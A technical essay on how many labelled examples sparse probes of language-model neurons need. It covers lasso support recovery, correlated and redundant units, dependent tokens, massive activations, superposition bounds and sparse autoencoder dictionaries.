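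Gamarnik and Zadik (2017), in *Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression. Algorithmic Barriers and a Local Search Algorithm*, gave evidence that the difficulty is real. They assumed that the relevant weights stay above a fixed size and that the noise is much weaker than the total signal. Between n* and a small constant times k log p, the lasso's weights are far from the true ones for a wide range of penalties, including those recommended in theory for larger samples. In this range, the sets that fit nearly as well as possible also fall into two groups, one that overlaps heavily with the true support and one that hardly overlaps with it, with no sets in between. A method that improves its set by swapping one unit at a time can therefore get stuck in the wrong group. Once n exceeds a large enough constant times k log p, the gap between the groups disappears and a simple local search finds the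 support. Such gaps accompany computational hardness in many other problems, but they do not prove that every fast method fails.

The gap is probably a minor concern for small probes. It requires strong signals, but weak units drive up the sample size in probing. When the squared weights are of order 1/k, the information limit is itself of order k log p, so there is no gap in the rate. Binary labels also limit the gap, because identifying five neurons out of 16,384 takes at least 63 labels however strong the neurons are.

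A possible exception is a label that depends on the size of a weighted sum of activations but not on its sign. *Efficient reductions from a Gaussian source with applications to statistical-computational tradeoffs* (2025) gives evidence that fast methods need on the order of k² observations for such labels, while the information limit grows only as k. The difference is small for five units but could be large for a hundred.

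General, correlated designs are less well understood. According to *Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports* (2025), known fast algorithms need exponentially more samples than suffice in principle, and there is no widely accepted example of a hard random design. The paper shows that the problem becomes tractable when the support is a uniformly random set. However, it measures success by prediction error, so success would not establish that the selected units are the right ones. A network's relevant units may also be far from a random set.

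*The Condition-Number Barrier in Sparse Least Squares* (2026) links the difficulty to the restricted condition number, which is large when a small group of variables is close to redundant. Its hardness result depends on an assumption about a problem in graph theory. The paper also describes an older example in which forward stepwise selection, which adds one variable at a time, selects only irrelevant variables. This example does not show that other algorithms must fail.

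*Linear Functional Testing with General Loadings in Sparse Regression* (2026) studies tests on weighted combinations of the regression weights. The computational barrier in that setting comes from not knowing how the variables covary. A prober may largely avoid this barrier, since unlabelled text is easy to obtain and is enough to estimate the covariance of the activations.

Several of these results rely on proofs that no low-degree polynomial in the data solves a problem, which researchers take as evidence that no fast algorithm does. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, surveys this approach and discusses how far to trust such evidence. *A Computational Transition for Detecting Multivariate Shuffled Linear Regression by Low-Degree Polynomials* (2025) notes that researchers have found counterexamples to the conjecture behind the approach, and that a lattice-based algorithm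 outperforms low-degree methods in shuffled regression, where the responses have lost their order. The predicted barriers have a good record, but a new algorithm could still overturn one.

### The rules that sparse probing uses

Gurnee and colleagues describe five ways to select k neurons. The first two score each neuron separately, and the other three fit several neurons together. In each case, the experimenter then fits a new logistic regression on the selected neurons.

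**Mean difference** ranks neurons by the gap between their class means. Under independence, it's possible to work out how many examples make all p scores accurate enough. Suppose that half of the n examples are positive and that every neuron has a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Each score is then a difference between two averages of n/2 values, with standard error 2/√n. The probability that one estimated gap is off by more than t is at most 2 exp(−nt²/8), so the probability that any of the p gaps is off by more than t is at most 2p exp(−nt²/8). If every error is below d/2, each neuron with a true gap of at least d ranks above each neuron with a true gap of zero. Setting t = d/2 and allowing a failure probability of δ gives

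n ≥ 32 log(2p/δ) / d².

For d = 0.1, 16,384 neurons and δ = 0.05, this condition requires about 43,000 examples. It is stricter than necessary, because recovery fails only if an irrelevant neuron ranks above a relevant one, and most errors are too small to cause that. The earlier direct calculation for a single neuron gave about 13,000. Both figures have the same form as the lower bound, 8 log p / d², so when one neuron carries the label, no other rule can improve on mean difference by more than a constant factor.

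Adding up the p probabilities is valid even if the neurons are correlated. Independence matters because it makes the true gap of every irrelevant neuron zero. The common scale matters too, because if an experimenter ranks raw differences, an irrelevant neuron whose activations vary five times as much as the others' will show chance gaps five times as large.

Mean difference becomes less sample-efficient when several neurons carry the label, because it treats the other neurons as noise when scoring each one. In the earlier example of a weak fifth neuron beside four strong ones, the floor was about 41,000 labels, but mean difference needs roughly 215,000 because the fifth neuron's class means differ by only about 0.019 standard deviations. When the neurons are equally weak, it needs almost no extra labels. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery* (2008) similarly presents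 a very simple algorithm whose sufficient sample size is within a constant factor of the lasso's.

**Mutual information** between a neuron's activation and the label is about d²/8 for the Gaussian neurons above, so it ranks them in the same order as the mean difference. It can also detect other kinds of dependence. For example, a neuron that takes extreme values in both directions on positive examples can have a mean difference of zero, and then no amount of data will make it detectable by mean difference. However, estimates of mutual information are noisier. If an experimenter computes them by sorting activations into ten equally full bins, finding a neuron with a simple shift in its mean takes roughly 60 per cent more examples than it does when ranking by mean difference.

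The **L1-penalised weights** rule fits a probe to many neurons at once and keeps the k neurons with the largest weights. The joint fit removes the strong neurons' contribution before the weak ones are assessed. The closest theory is the results for the lasso and penalised logistic regression, but these require every irrelevant weight to be exactly zero. The ranking requires only that relevant weights be larger than irrelevant ones, so it could succeed in some cases that the theorems count as failures.

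**Adaptive thresholding** fits a probe, keeps the neurons with the largest weights, refits on those, and repeats with fewer neurons each time. Gurnee and colleagues used it to go from 256 neurons down to 1. The first fit is the least precise because the probe has the most weights to estimate. In ordinary least squares with 1,024 independent neurons and 3,000 examples, each weight is about as uncertain as it would be with a single neuron and 1,975 examples. Later fits are more precise, but the procedure cannot restore a neuron it has dropped.

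**Optimal sparse probing** searches directly for the best-fitting set with a cutting-plane algorithm, which repeatedly tightens a bound on how well any set could fit until the best set found so far reaches the bound. Gurnee and colleagues recommend mean difference when speed matters most, adaptive thresholding for a wide range of k, and optimal sparse probing when the experimenter needs a formal guarantee and has enough compute.

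### What the certificate covers

The formal guarantee covers only the neurons included in the search, which are selected beforehand by a faster rule. Gurnee and colleagues first filtered neurons by mean difference, then ran their exact search on 50 candidates. Suppose that one neuron in a layer of 16,384 carries the label with a gap of 0.1 standard deviations, and that the experimenter has 3,000 examples. The neuron is among the 1,024 largest mean differences about 81 per cent of the time, but among the 50 largest only about 41 per cent of the time. An exact search over the top 50 would therefore miss the right neuron in most repetitions, even though its answer would be provably optimal among those candidates.

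Searching all 16,384 neurons would not help much. With k = 1, the best-fitting neuron is nearly always the one with the largest mean difference, and with 3,000 examples that neuron is the right one only about 10% of the time. The certificate would be valid every time, even when the search picks the wrong neuron, because in a sample this size some irrelevant neuron usually fits better than the relevant one.

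If a k-sparse probe performs poorly, the certificate lets the experimenter rule out a bad search among the candidates as the cause. This partly answers Antverg and Belinkov's objection that a single score mixes the quality of the ranking with the quality of the classifier.

Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017), in *Sparse Classification*, tested when the optimal set of variables is also the true one. Their cutting-plane method solves sparse logistic regression exactly, within minutes, for examples and variables in the tens of thousands. On synthetic data, the optimal set matched the true set only above a sample size n₀. Below n₀, the solver also took a long time to find the optimum. They proved, under assumptions about how the data arise, that n₀ is less than a constant times (2 + σ²)k log(p − k), a bound that grows with k and p in the same way as the lasso threshold. A slow search may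 therefore be a sign of too few examples, although the evidence comes from synthetic data. On real gene data, where the true set is unknown, sparse logistic regression selected 50 genes and the lasso 171, with similar predictive accuracy.

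## Correlated units and dependent examples

Most of the sample sizes so far assume that units and examples are independent, but in activation data neither are. Neurons in one layer compute weighted sums of the same inputs, so many of their activations are correlated. Tokens from one passage share a topic, a style and usually an author. Correlated units are harder to tell apart, and they can make some selection methods choose the wrong set of units however large the sample is. Dependent examples provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

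### The distinctive part of a signal

Guo, Zhu and Fan (2020), in *Best subset selection is robust against design dependence*, analyzed how correlation affects exhaustive search in the linear model. A competing set that lacks some of the relevant units can be distinguished from the true set only by the part of the signal that remains unexplained when the missing units are predicted from the competing set by linear regression. The identifiability margin is the smallest value of this remainder per missing unit, taken over all competing sets. Exhaustive search succeeds with high probability if the margin exceeds a constant times σ² log p / n, and Guo and colleagues proved that a condition of similar form is nearly necessary.

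If a rival set of units explains a share R² of the variance of a unit it omits, a weight of b on that unit contributes only b²(1 − R²) to the margin. The required sample size therefore grows as 1/(1 − R²). When the rival set is a single unit whose correlation with the omitted unit is c, R² equals c². *Understanding Best Subset Selection* (Roy, Tewari and Zhu, 2023) derives the same factor of 1 − c² for a support of one unit.

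The table adds a direct calculation for probing two correlated neurons. One carries a balanced label, with a gap of 0.1 standard deviations between its class means, and the other is irrelevant. The last column gives the number of labels needed to pick the right neuron 95 per cent of the time.

| Correlation | Factor 1/(1 − c²) | Labels needed to choose between the two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 4,300 |
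| 0.9 | 5.3 | 22,000 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 216,000 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 2,200,000 |

Finding one such neuron among 16,384 independent ones took about 13,000 labels. Distinguishing that neuron from a single near copy with correlation 0.99 takes more than 16 times as many.

Weak pairwise correlations can also combine to make a unit's weight much harder to estimate. If ten independent units each have a correlation of 0.3 with a relevant unit, together they explain 90 per cent of its variance. A method that fits all the units at once then needs ten times as many examples to estimate the relevant unit's weight as precisely as it could without the correlations. Exhaustive search is less affected when k is small, because a competing candidate can use only k units.

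With an exact copy, the margin is zero. The true set and the rival then produce the same distribution of responses, so no amount of data can identify the support. The margin can also be zero when no two units are identical. Guo and colleagues give a four-unit example in which a weighted sum of units 3 and 4 always equals the sum of units 1 and 2. Both pairs fit equally well, so exhaustive search cannot choose between them. The lasso picks {1, 2} because that pair needs smaller weights, even if the true pair is {3, 4}.

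Correlation among the irrelevant units alone does no such harm. It can even help, because near copies give fewer independent chances for an irrelevant unit to be chosen over the relevant one. Roy and colleagues simulated 2,000 variables with 500 observations. Only one variable was relevant, with a weight of 0.1, and it was independent of the rest. The recovery rate rose as the irrelevant variables became more correlated with one another.

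### An irrelevant unit that ranks first

So far, correlation has only increased the number of examples needed to identify the relevant units. It can also make the lasso and mean difference select the wrong units, however many examples are available. Let units 1 and 2 have independent standard Gaussian activations, and let the response be Y = X₁ + X₂ + W, where the noise W has variance 1. Unit 3 is irrelevant, but its activation is 0.6X₁ + 0.6X₂ plus independent noise that brings its variance to 1, so its correlation with each relevant unit is 0.6.

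The covariance of unit 3 with the response is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, while units 1 and 2 each have a covariance of 1. If the label is "yes" whenever Y is positive, the class means differ by about 1.11 standard deviations for unit 3 and 0.92 for the others. Ranking by mean difference therefore puts the irrelevant unit first, and more data only make this more certain. Unit 3 is also the best single predictor:

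| Units in the probe | r² with the response | Accuracy with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (or 2) | 0.33 | 69.6% |
| 3 | 0.48 | 74.4% |
| 1 and 3 (or 2 and 3) | 0.52 | 75.7% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.67 | 80.4% |

Exhaustive search with k = 2 finds the right pair, but it needs about 2.3 times as many observations as it would if unit 3 were independent, because the margin is 0.44 instead of 1.

The lasso cannot reliably select the set {1, 2} at any sample size. With unlimited data, and with the penalty λ on the same scale as before, all the weights are zero when λ is above 1.2. Between 1.2 and 0.7, only unit 3 is selected. Below 0.7, all three units have non-zero weights for any positive λ, and the weight of unit 3 is 5λ/7. No positive λ therefore gives the set {1, 2}. In a finite sample, noise can set the weight of unit 3 to zero at a very small penalty, but the chance of this approaches only one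 half as the sample grows, even if the experimenter could choose the penalty in hindsight.

The lasso selects unit 3 because it shrinks the weights of the relevant units, 1 and 2. If it selected only those two, it would leave λ(X₁ + X₂) unexplained. Unit 3's covariance with this remainder is 1.2λ, which exceeds λ, so the lasso must include it.

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, stated the general rule, which they called the irrepresentable condition. Regress an irrelevant unit on all the relevant ones, give each coefficient the sign of that relevant unit's true weight, and add them up. The absolute value of the sum must be below 1 for every irrelevant unit. In matrix form the condition is

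|C₂₁C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β)| < 1,

where C₁₁ is the covariance matrix of the relevant units, C₂₁ contains the covariances between irrelevant and relevant units, and β contains the relevant weights. For a fixed number of variables, Zhao and Yu proved that the lasso recovers the support and its signs with probability tending to one if every sum stays below 1 by a fixed amount. If a sum exceeds 1, no choice of penalty achieves this.

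Whether the lasso succeeds depends on the signs of the true weights as well as the correlations. If the response were X₂ − X₁ plus noise, the two coefficients of 0.6 would cancel and the lasso would succeed. Zhao and Yu simulated both cases with 1,000 observations and coefficients of 2/3. When the true weights were 2 and 3, the lasso selected the irrelevant variable first and never dropped it, but when they were −2 and 3, it selected the correct variables at a suitable penalty.

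For a support of one unit, the condition holds unless another unit is an exact copy, so only sample size limits a search for a single neuron. The condition becomes harder to meet as the support grows. Zhao and Yu show that it holds for k relevant units whenever every pairwise correlation is below 1/(2k − 1), which is 0.33 for two units, 0.11 for five and 0.01 for fifty. When they drew random covariance matrices for 256 variables, 19.5 per cent of the matrices met the condition with 32 relevant variables, and none did with 64. A network's covariance matrix is not random in this way, but an experimenter can compute the sums for any proposed support from unlabelled activations with very little computation.

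Failure of the condition matters less for a probe that ranks units by their lasso weights. In the example, units 1 and 2 have larger weights than unit 3 when λ is below about 0.47, so keeping the top two gives the right answer. Meinshausen and Yu (2009) proved a general result of this kind in *Lasso-Type Recovery of Sparse Representations for High-Dimensional Data*. Under weaker conditions, which still rule out near-perfect linear dependence, the lasso keeps all the important variables and adds a limited number of irrelevant ones with small weights. It can then be used as a first filter before an exact search.

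Guo and colleagues compared several methods on 1,000 variables, 50 of them relevant, with about 690 observations. With high noise and strong correlation, neither the lasso nor ranking by correlation with the response found more than a fifth of the relevant variables while keeping the share of wrong selections below 10 per cent. Iterative hard thresholding did much better. It repeatedly adds the variables that best explain the residual, refits, and drops the weakest. The adaptive thresholding that sparse probing uses also refits and drops neurons but never adds one back, so these results probably overstate how well it would do.

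### Redundancy in real activations

Units in real networks often carry much of the same information. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) recorded the activations of the older language models BERT and XLNet on about 44,000 tokens and grouped neurons with similar activation patterns. They kept one random neuron from each group and trained classifiers on what remained. They could discard 85 per cent of BERT's neurons and 92 per cent of XLNet's without losing accuracy on their tasks. The grouping was loose, allowing correlations as low as about 0.3, so most of the discarded neurons were not near copies. With stricter grouping, about 95 per cent of the groups contained neurons from a single layer or from neighbouring ones. An experimenter who adds the next layer to the candidates is therefore likely to add neurons that are hard to distinguish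 from those already there.

Gurnee and colleagues warn that a search for the sparsest classifier may miss important neurons that are redundant within the probing dataset. If two neurons carry the same information about the label, the second adds nothing to the fit, so a probe with few weights leaves it out. This redundancy may come from the choice of texts rather than from the network. For example, a neuron for French and a neuron for text about France might activate on the same parliamentary speeches but on different travel guides.

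A probe selects among redundant neurons partly by chance. *A critical review of LASSO and its derivatives for variable selection* (2020), citing earlier work on the elastic net, notes that the lasso tends to pick one or a few of a group of highly correlated variables at random. Gurnee and colleagues found that even eight randomly chosen neurons predicted well, with an average F1 of 0.755, compared with 0.89 to 0.91 for the selection methods. However, the study had already filtered each layer by mean difference.

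### Massive activations

Massive activations are a much stronger source of correlation in some language models. They are unusually large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, often almost regardless of the text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied them in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. In the middle layers of their models, a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance. If that direction accounts for 97 per cent of the variance in each of two units, it alone gives them a correlation of magnitude 0.97 and raises the required sample size by a factor of about 17.

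Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, which express a language model's activations as sparse combinations of learned features, several times on the same data with different random starts. They ranked the features by how much the model's predictions worsened without each one. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

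Many different sets of features can reproduce the dominant direction exactly, and the training objective scores them all equally. This is the same lack of identifiability as in the four-unit example, and a penalty on the size of the coefficients again selects one set. With the penalty, the share of GPT-2's top 50 features that recurred across runs rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent. This agreement comes partly from the penalty, so it isn't enough to show that the model uses these features.

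Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of top features that recurred from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent in the affected models. *Factor-Augmented Regularized Model for Hazard Regression* (2022) applies the same idea to survival data, where subtracting shared factors makes the irrepresentable condition more likely to hold. A simpler fix is to leave out the first token of each text, where massive activations often occur. This cut the direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but it stayed at 99.7 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B.

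The problem is hard to detect from a probe's accuracy. On four text classification tasks, probes on 20 features from the corrected autoencoders differed in accuracy from probes on the standard ones by less than one percentage point on average. These results concern the residual stream and dictionaries trained on it. The neurons that Gurnee and colleagues probed are inside the layers, after the non-linear function, and may be less affected.

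### How many examples there really are

The part-of-speech data in Gurnee and colleagues' study had 281,044 tokens, but they came from only 1,438 sequences, or about 195 tokens each. Suppose that every pair of tokens in a sequence has correlation ρ, that different sequences are independent, and that each sequence has m tokens. The variance of an average over all n tokens is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent tokens. The effective sample size, the number of independent tokens that would give the same precision, is

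n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

An assumed correlation of ρ = 0.1 leaves about 13,700 effective examples, while ρ = 0.01 would leave about 95,000 and ρ = 0.5 only about 2,900. At ρ = 0.1, longer sequences would barely help, because 1,438 sequences of any length would provide at most 14,380 effective examples.

For a balanced label and a layer of 16,384 neurons, the ratio of required to available information reaches 1 at a gap of 0.017 standard deviations with 281,044 independent tokens, and at a gap of 0.075 with 13,700. A study that counted all 281,044 tokens as independent, when they were equivalent to only 13,700 independent ones, would therefore overstate its sensitivity by a factor of more than four.

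The right value of ρ depends on the label as well as the activations. For mean difference, the relevant correlation is between the tokens' contributions to the score. If a neuron is slightly more active throughout a sequence with as many nouns as other words, the shift raises both class means equally and cancels. For parts of speech, the loss could then be much smaller than the correlation of raw activations suggests. The shift does not cancel if every token in a passage has the same label. The language data contained 14.35 million tokens, but since each of the 28,084 passages has one language, the labels contain at most 28,084 bits. The study averaged activations over each passage, which avoids counting tokens from the same passage as independent examples.

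Examples can also depend on one another across passages. In a dataset of facts about people, the same name may recur in many texts, so a probe meant to find a neuron for politicians could instead find neurons for a few famous people. Gurnee and colleagues allowed each name at most three times per dataset. Even if repeated names add no new information, the 3,000 examples for party membership still count as at least 1,000.

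### Rare features and heavy tails

Dependence between examples is an especially serious problem for rare features. A neuron that is active on one token in 10,000 would be active about 28 times in the part-of-speech data. Rare terms tend to recur within a document, so those 28 tokens might come from only a few sequences.

A probe can score well on one feature even when the neuron also responds to another, if the other is rare in the data. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95. By raw count, titles made up less than half of its activations, and most of the rest were on section headings. Headings are so rare among random non-title tokens that they hardly affected the score.

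Heavy-tailed activations, which are usually small but occasionally enormous, produce large differences between class means by chance. Suppose each of 16,384 irrelevant neurons is zero except on one token in 10,000, where its value is 100, so its standard deviation is about 1. With 1,000 balanced examples, about 37 neurons would have two such tokens in one class and none in the other, giving a gap of 0.4 between their class means. The largest chance gap for Gaussian neurons was about 0.26.

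Dividing each gap by the neuron's standard deviation in the same sample removes most of these false leads, because the tokens that create the gap also inflate the standard deviation. The F-statistic makes this correction. Gurnee and colleagues tried it and got almost the same average F1 as with raw mean differences, so heavy tails may not have mattered much for prediction in their data. The two rules could still differ more in which neurons they select.

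### Remedies

**Grouping units** avoids distinctions that the data cannot support. An experimenter clusters the units by correlation, which requires no labels, and then selects clusters. If every neuron in the layer had one twin with correlation 0.99, roughly 13,000 labels would be enough to find the right pair, but identifying the right member would take 216,000. Grouping also fits lasso theory. Zhao and Yu proved that when blocks of units are uncorrelated with one another, the irrepresentable condition holds overall if it holds within each block. *A Component Lasso* (2013) uses this result so that only irrelevant variables in the same block as a relevant one can interfere with selection.

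The drawback of grouping units is that the cut-off is arbitrary. In the three-unit example, a cut-off of 0.5 could put all three units in one group and hide a distinction that an exact search can recover. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues kept one random member of each group, which is fine for prediction but gives no information about that member in particular.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest **iterative removal**, in which the experimenter finds the best units, removes them from the candidates, and probes again until accuracy falls to chance. This can uncover redundant neurons that the first probe missed, but it finds every unit that predicts the label, whether or not the unit is relevant. In the example, unit 3 still has an accuracy of 74.4 per cent after units 1 and 2 are removed. The result is better read as a list of units that carry information about the label. Removing a unit from the candidates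 also does not change the network, so it does not test redundancy under ablation.

**Choosing texts on which the candidate units differ** reduces the correlation directly. For the neuron and its twin with correlation 0.99, an experimenter could record both on a large unlabelled corpus and label only the 1 per cent of tokens where they differ most. If the activations are Gaussian, the average squared difference on those tokens is about 8.4 times larger than on the whole corpus, which cuts the number of labels needed from 216,000 to about 26,000. The experimenter would need about 2.6 million unlabelled tokens, which are easy to collect. The reduction depends on the label having the same relation to the activations on these unusual tokens as elsewhere, and the method cannot distinguish a neuron from an exact copy because the two never differ.

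**Sampling by document** reduces dependence between examples. For a fixed number of labels, one token from each of many documents gives more information than many tokens from a few. If ρ is 0.1, about 13,700 tokens from separate documents give as much information as all 281,044 in the part-of-speech data. Held-out examples should also come from documents not used in training, or the probe's test score will partly reflect topics and phrases from its training data.

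Repeating the selection on random subsets of whole documents shows how much the list of units depends on the sample. The 2020 review of the lasso describes a formal version, stability selection with a randomised lasso, which aims at consistent selection even when the irrepresentable condition fails. Two highly correlated units may each be selected in only half of the subsets and both miss the selection threshold, so it makes sense to count selections by group. Knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the units that preserve their correlations, offer another check on false selections.

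## Directions, superposition and learned dictionaries

A label can have a sparse support in one set of coordinates and a dense one in another. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, each pattern of activations is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. If a single neuron carries the label, the true weight vector lies along that neuron's axis. Expressing both the activations and the weights in randomly rotated axes leaves every weighted sum unchanged, so the best probe predicts exactly as well as before. But a weight vector of length 1 now has a component of about 1/64 along a typical axis, and the support has grown from 1 coordinate to 4,096.

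If the original activations are independent standard Gaussians, as most of the theorems assume, the rotated ones have the same distribution, so unlabelled data cannot distinguish the two sets of axes. The small sample sizes for sparse supports therefore depend on choosing the right units before collecting labels.

There is reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful axes, because the non-linearity acts on each neuron separately. Two features that share a neuron can interfere with each other, so a network may do better by giving them separate neurons. Gurnee and colleagues therefore probed activations just after the non-linearity. The residual stream has no such step. Rotating it and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it should leave the network's outputs unchanged, so there is little reason for a feature to line up with one coordinate. Quirks of the optimiser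 can still favour particular coordinates, however, and the massive activations in a few residual-stream dimensions show that some coordinates do stand out.

Gurnee and colleagues used their compound-word data to compare single neurons with random mixtures of all the neurons in a layer, which they made by multiplying the activations by a random matrix. From each set, they took the 100 coordinates with the largest mean differences, fitted a probe to each one alone, and compared the 50 best by held-out F1, averaging over five random matrices. Single neurons predicted better than the mixtures. Usually one to five neurons predicted clearly better than the rest, though a long tail of others still predicted well. The experiment shows that neurons are better units than arbitrary directions, but another set of directions could be better still.

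Many of the neurons also responded to unrelated phrases. For "social security", the study found three such neurons in one layer whose summed activation separated the phrase almost perfectly from the other word combinations in the data. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Neurons that respond to unrelated phrases are not enough to establish superposition, though. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that rotating feature directions that do not overlap at all also produces such neurons.

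### Labels needed for a dense direction

When a label depends on a direction spread over every unit, listing the support is pointless. A better measure of success is the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose the noise is isotropic, meaning that within each class the activations vary independently with standard deviation 1 along every axis. The class means lie d apart along an unknown direction. With n balanced examples, the difference between the observed class means is the true difference, of length d, plus an error with variance 4/n along each of the p axes. The error has length of about √(4p/n) and is nearly at right angles to the true direction. The cosine is therefore about

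1 / √(1 + 4p/(nd²)).

The table applies this to p = 4,096 and d = 2. The last column gives the accuracy of a probe that uses the estimated direction with the best threshold. A probe along the true direction would reach 84.1 per cent.

| Balanced examples | Cosine with the true direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.09 | 53.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 67.1% |
| 4,096 | 0.71 | 76.0% |
| 16,384 | 0.89 | 81.4% |
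| 100,000 | 0.98 | 83.6% |

If every direction is equally plausible beforehand, the difference between the class means contains all the information that the labels give about the direction, and no other method achieves a higher average cosine from the labelled examples alone.

A sparse direction takes far fewer examples to recover than a dense one. If the same gap of two standard deviations lay along a single neuron, ranking by mean difference would find it among 4,096 independent neurons 95 per cent of the time with about 30 examples. If ten neurons shared the gap equally, finding all ten would take roughly 400 examples. Reaching a cosine of 0.9 with a dense direction takes about 17,500. The number of examples needed grows with k log p when k of the p neurons carry the gap, and with p when the direction is dense, so doubling the number of neurons adds only about two examples in the single-neuron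 case but doubles the number needed for the dense direction.

An experimenter needs thousands of labels to find a dense direction in the residual stream with a probe, even when the signal is strong. Probing for a few coordinates instead takes far fewer labels, but those coordinates are probably not the features the network relies on.

### Neurons needed to store a feature

Researchers have separately studied how many neurons a layer needs to hold a given number of features. Their bounds are on the number of neurons rather than labels, and they hold even for someone who already knows every feature's direction.

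Shi and colleagues give a small example in which two features share one dimension, with one pushing the activation up and the other pushing it down. If the two are rarely active together, a readout that keeps only positive values recovers the upward feature almost perfectly, and one that keeps only negative values recovers the downward feature. A linear readout cannot filter out the other feature, so it leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

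For the general case, let N neurons store m features, of which at most a are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activations are a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. Linear accessibility means that, for each feature, a fixed weighted sum of the activations returns its value to within an error ε. Classical results on compressed sensing show that if the features are linearly represented and the reader may use a non-linear method, a number of neurons of order

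a log(m/a)

is enough. Garg and colleagues prove that a linear reader needs at least the order of

(a²/log a) log(m/a),

and that a² log m is enough. The requirement is therefore nearly quadratic in the number of active features for linear reading, and linear for non-linear decoding. In both cases the number of stored features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

The square comes from interference. A weighted sum that reads one feature also picks up every other active feature, in proportion to the overlap between the weights and that feature's direction. If every overlap is below ε/a, then a active features with values between −1 and 1 together contribute less than ε. The largest overlap between random directions is of order √(log m / N), so it falls below ε/a once N is of order a² log m / ε². For the lower bound, Garg and colleagues show that with too few neurons, some weighted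 sum must overlap noticeably with at least 2a other features. At least a of these overlaps have the same sign, so an input that activates just those features produces a large error. Adding a bias and a non-linear activation function to the weighted sum does not greatly reduce the number of neurons needed.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, calculate these bounds for a million features with 100 active at once. They get about 920 dimensions for non-linear decoding and about 20,000 for linear reading. A typical width of 4,096 lies between the two. Both figures assume the unknown constants in the bounds equal one. The linear figure is also outside the range of the theorem, which requires ε to be above √5 a^(3/2)/√m. That threshold is about 2.2 here, while the features only range from −1 to 1. The example illustrates how the bounds grow, but it does not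 show that a layer of 4,096 neurons is too narrow.

The quadratic bound also demands a correct reading for every possible combination of active features, however unlucky. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes one set of active features, draws the feature directions at random, and asks that all m readings be within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Without noise, it is enough to have

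N ≥ (2a/ε²) ln(2m/δ),

which is linear in a. For a million features, 100 active, an error of 0.5 and a failure probability of 5 per cent, this gives about 14,000 neurons. By a rough calculation, random directions that had to work for every set of 100 features would need more than 600,000.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, find the same split for features that are either on or off and a reader that applies a threshold. The reader can handle up to the order of N/log m active features if they are chosen at random, but only about √N in the worst case. Real text probably falls in between, because its features occur together in regular patterns and training may have arranged their directions to suit those patterns.

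### How storage affects a probe

A probe has to read only one feature, which is a much weaker requirement than reading all m. If the directions are random and each active feature has the value 1, the other active features act as noise with variance of about a/N in every direction. With 100 active features and 4,096 neurons, the class means for any one feature are about 6.4 standard deviations apart. A linear probe along the right direction would be wrong on fewer than one input in a thousand, even though the layer is too narrow for Vompa's guarantee to cover all one million features.

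The same model gives the number of labels needed to find that direction. In the cosine formula, p is now N and d² is N/a, so the cosine becomes 1/√(1 + 4a/n). The width N cancels because a wider layer makes each feature easier to read but also adds weights to estimate. About 1,700 balanced examples therefore give a cosine of 0.9 whether the layer has 4,000 neurons or 40,000. The number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of active features.

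Garg and colleagues also point out that the direction a feature adds to the activations can differ from the direction that reads it best. Two features with overlapping directions can still be read perfectly if the weights that read each one are orthogonal to the other's direction. Mean difference estimates the direction a feature adds, provided the other features are unrelated to the label, while logistic regression is meant to estimate the direction that reads it. The two directions coincide when noise is isotropic, but they can differ when activations are correlated, no matter how many labels there are. A difference between the two estimates therefore does not necessarily mean that the sample is too small.

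### Learned dictionaries

If an experimenter knew the feature directions, each could serve as a candidate unit, and even a direction involving many neurons would again count as a single unit. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), such as those Delisle and Tan trained, are meant to learn these directions from unlabelled activations. The encoder computes coefficients called latents, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each latent by its learned direction and adds up the results. The learned directions together form the dictionary.

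With a correct dictionary, the number of labels needed to find one relevant latent grows only with log p, and the dictionary can be trained on unlabelled text, which is plentiful. Labels are less useful when the dictionary is wrong. If the cosine between a latent's direction and the true one is c, then under isotropic noise the gap between the latent's class means shrinks from d to cd, and the number of labels needed to find it grows by a factor of about 1/c². A cosine of 0.7 doubles the requirement, and a cosine of 0.3 multiplies it by 11. Other latents may pick up parts of the signal that this one misses, in which case the support also contains them.

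Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured such errors in synthetic data, where they knew the true directions. With 5,000 features and 10 active at once, the average cosine between learned and true directions was only about 0.2 to 0.35. An autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of the largest latents (a TopK SAE) activated about 10 latents per input, the correct number, but only 3 per cent of them matched active features. A standard autoencoder activated about 120, with fewer than 1 per cent correct.

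Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that poor recovery came mainly from the learned dictionary rather than the encoder. When they replaced the encoder with a lasso solved separately for each input, recovery hardly improved with the learned dictionary but was almost perfect with the true one.

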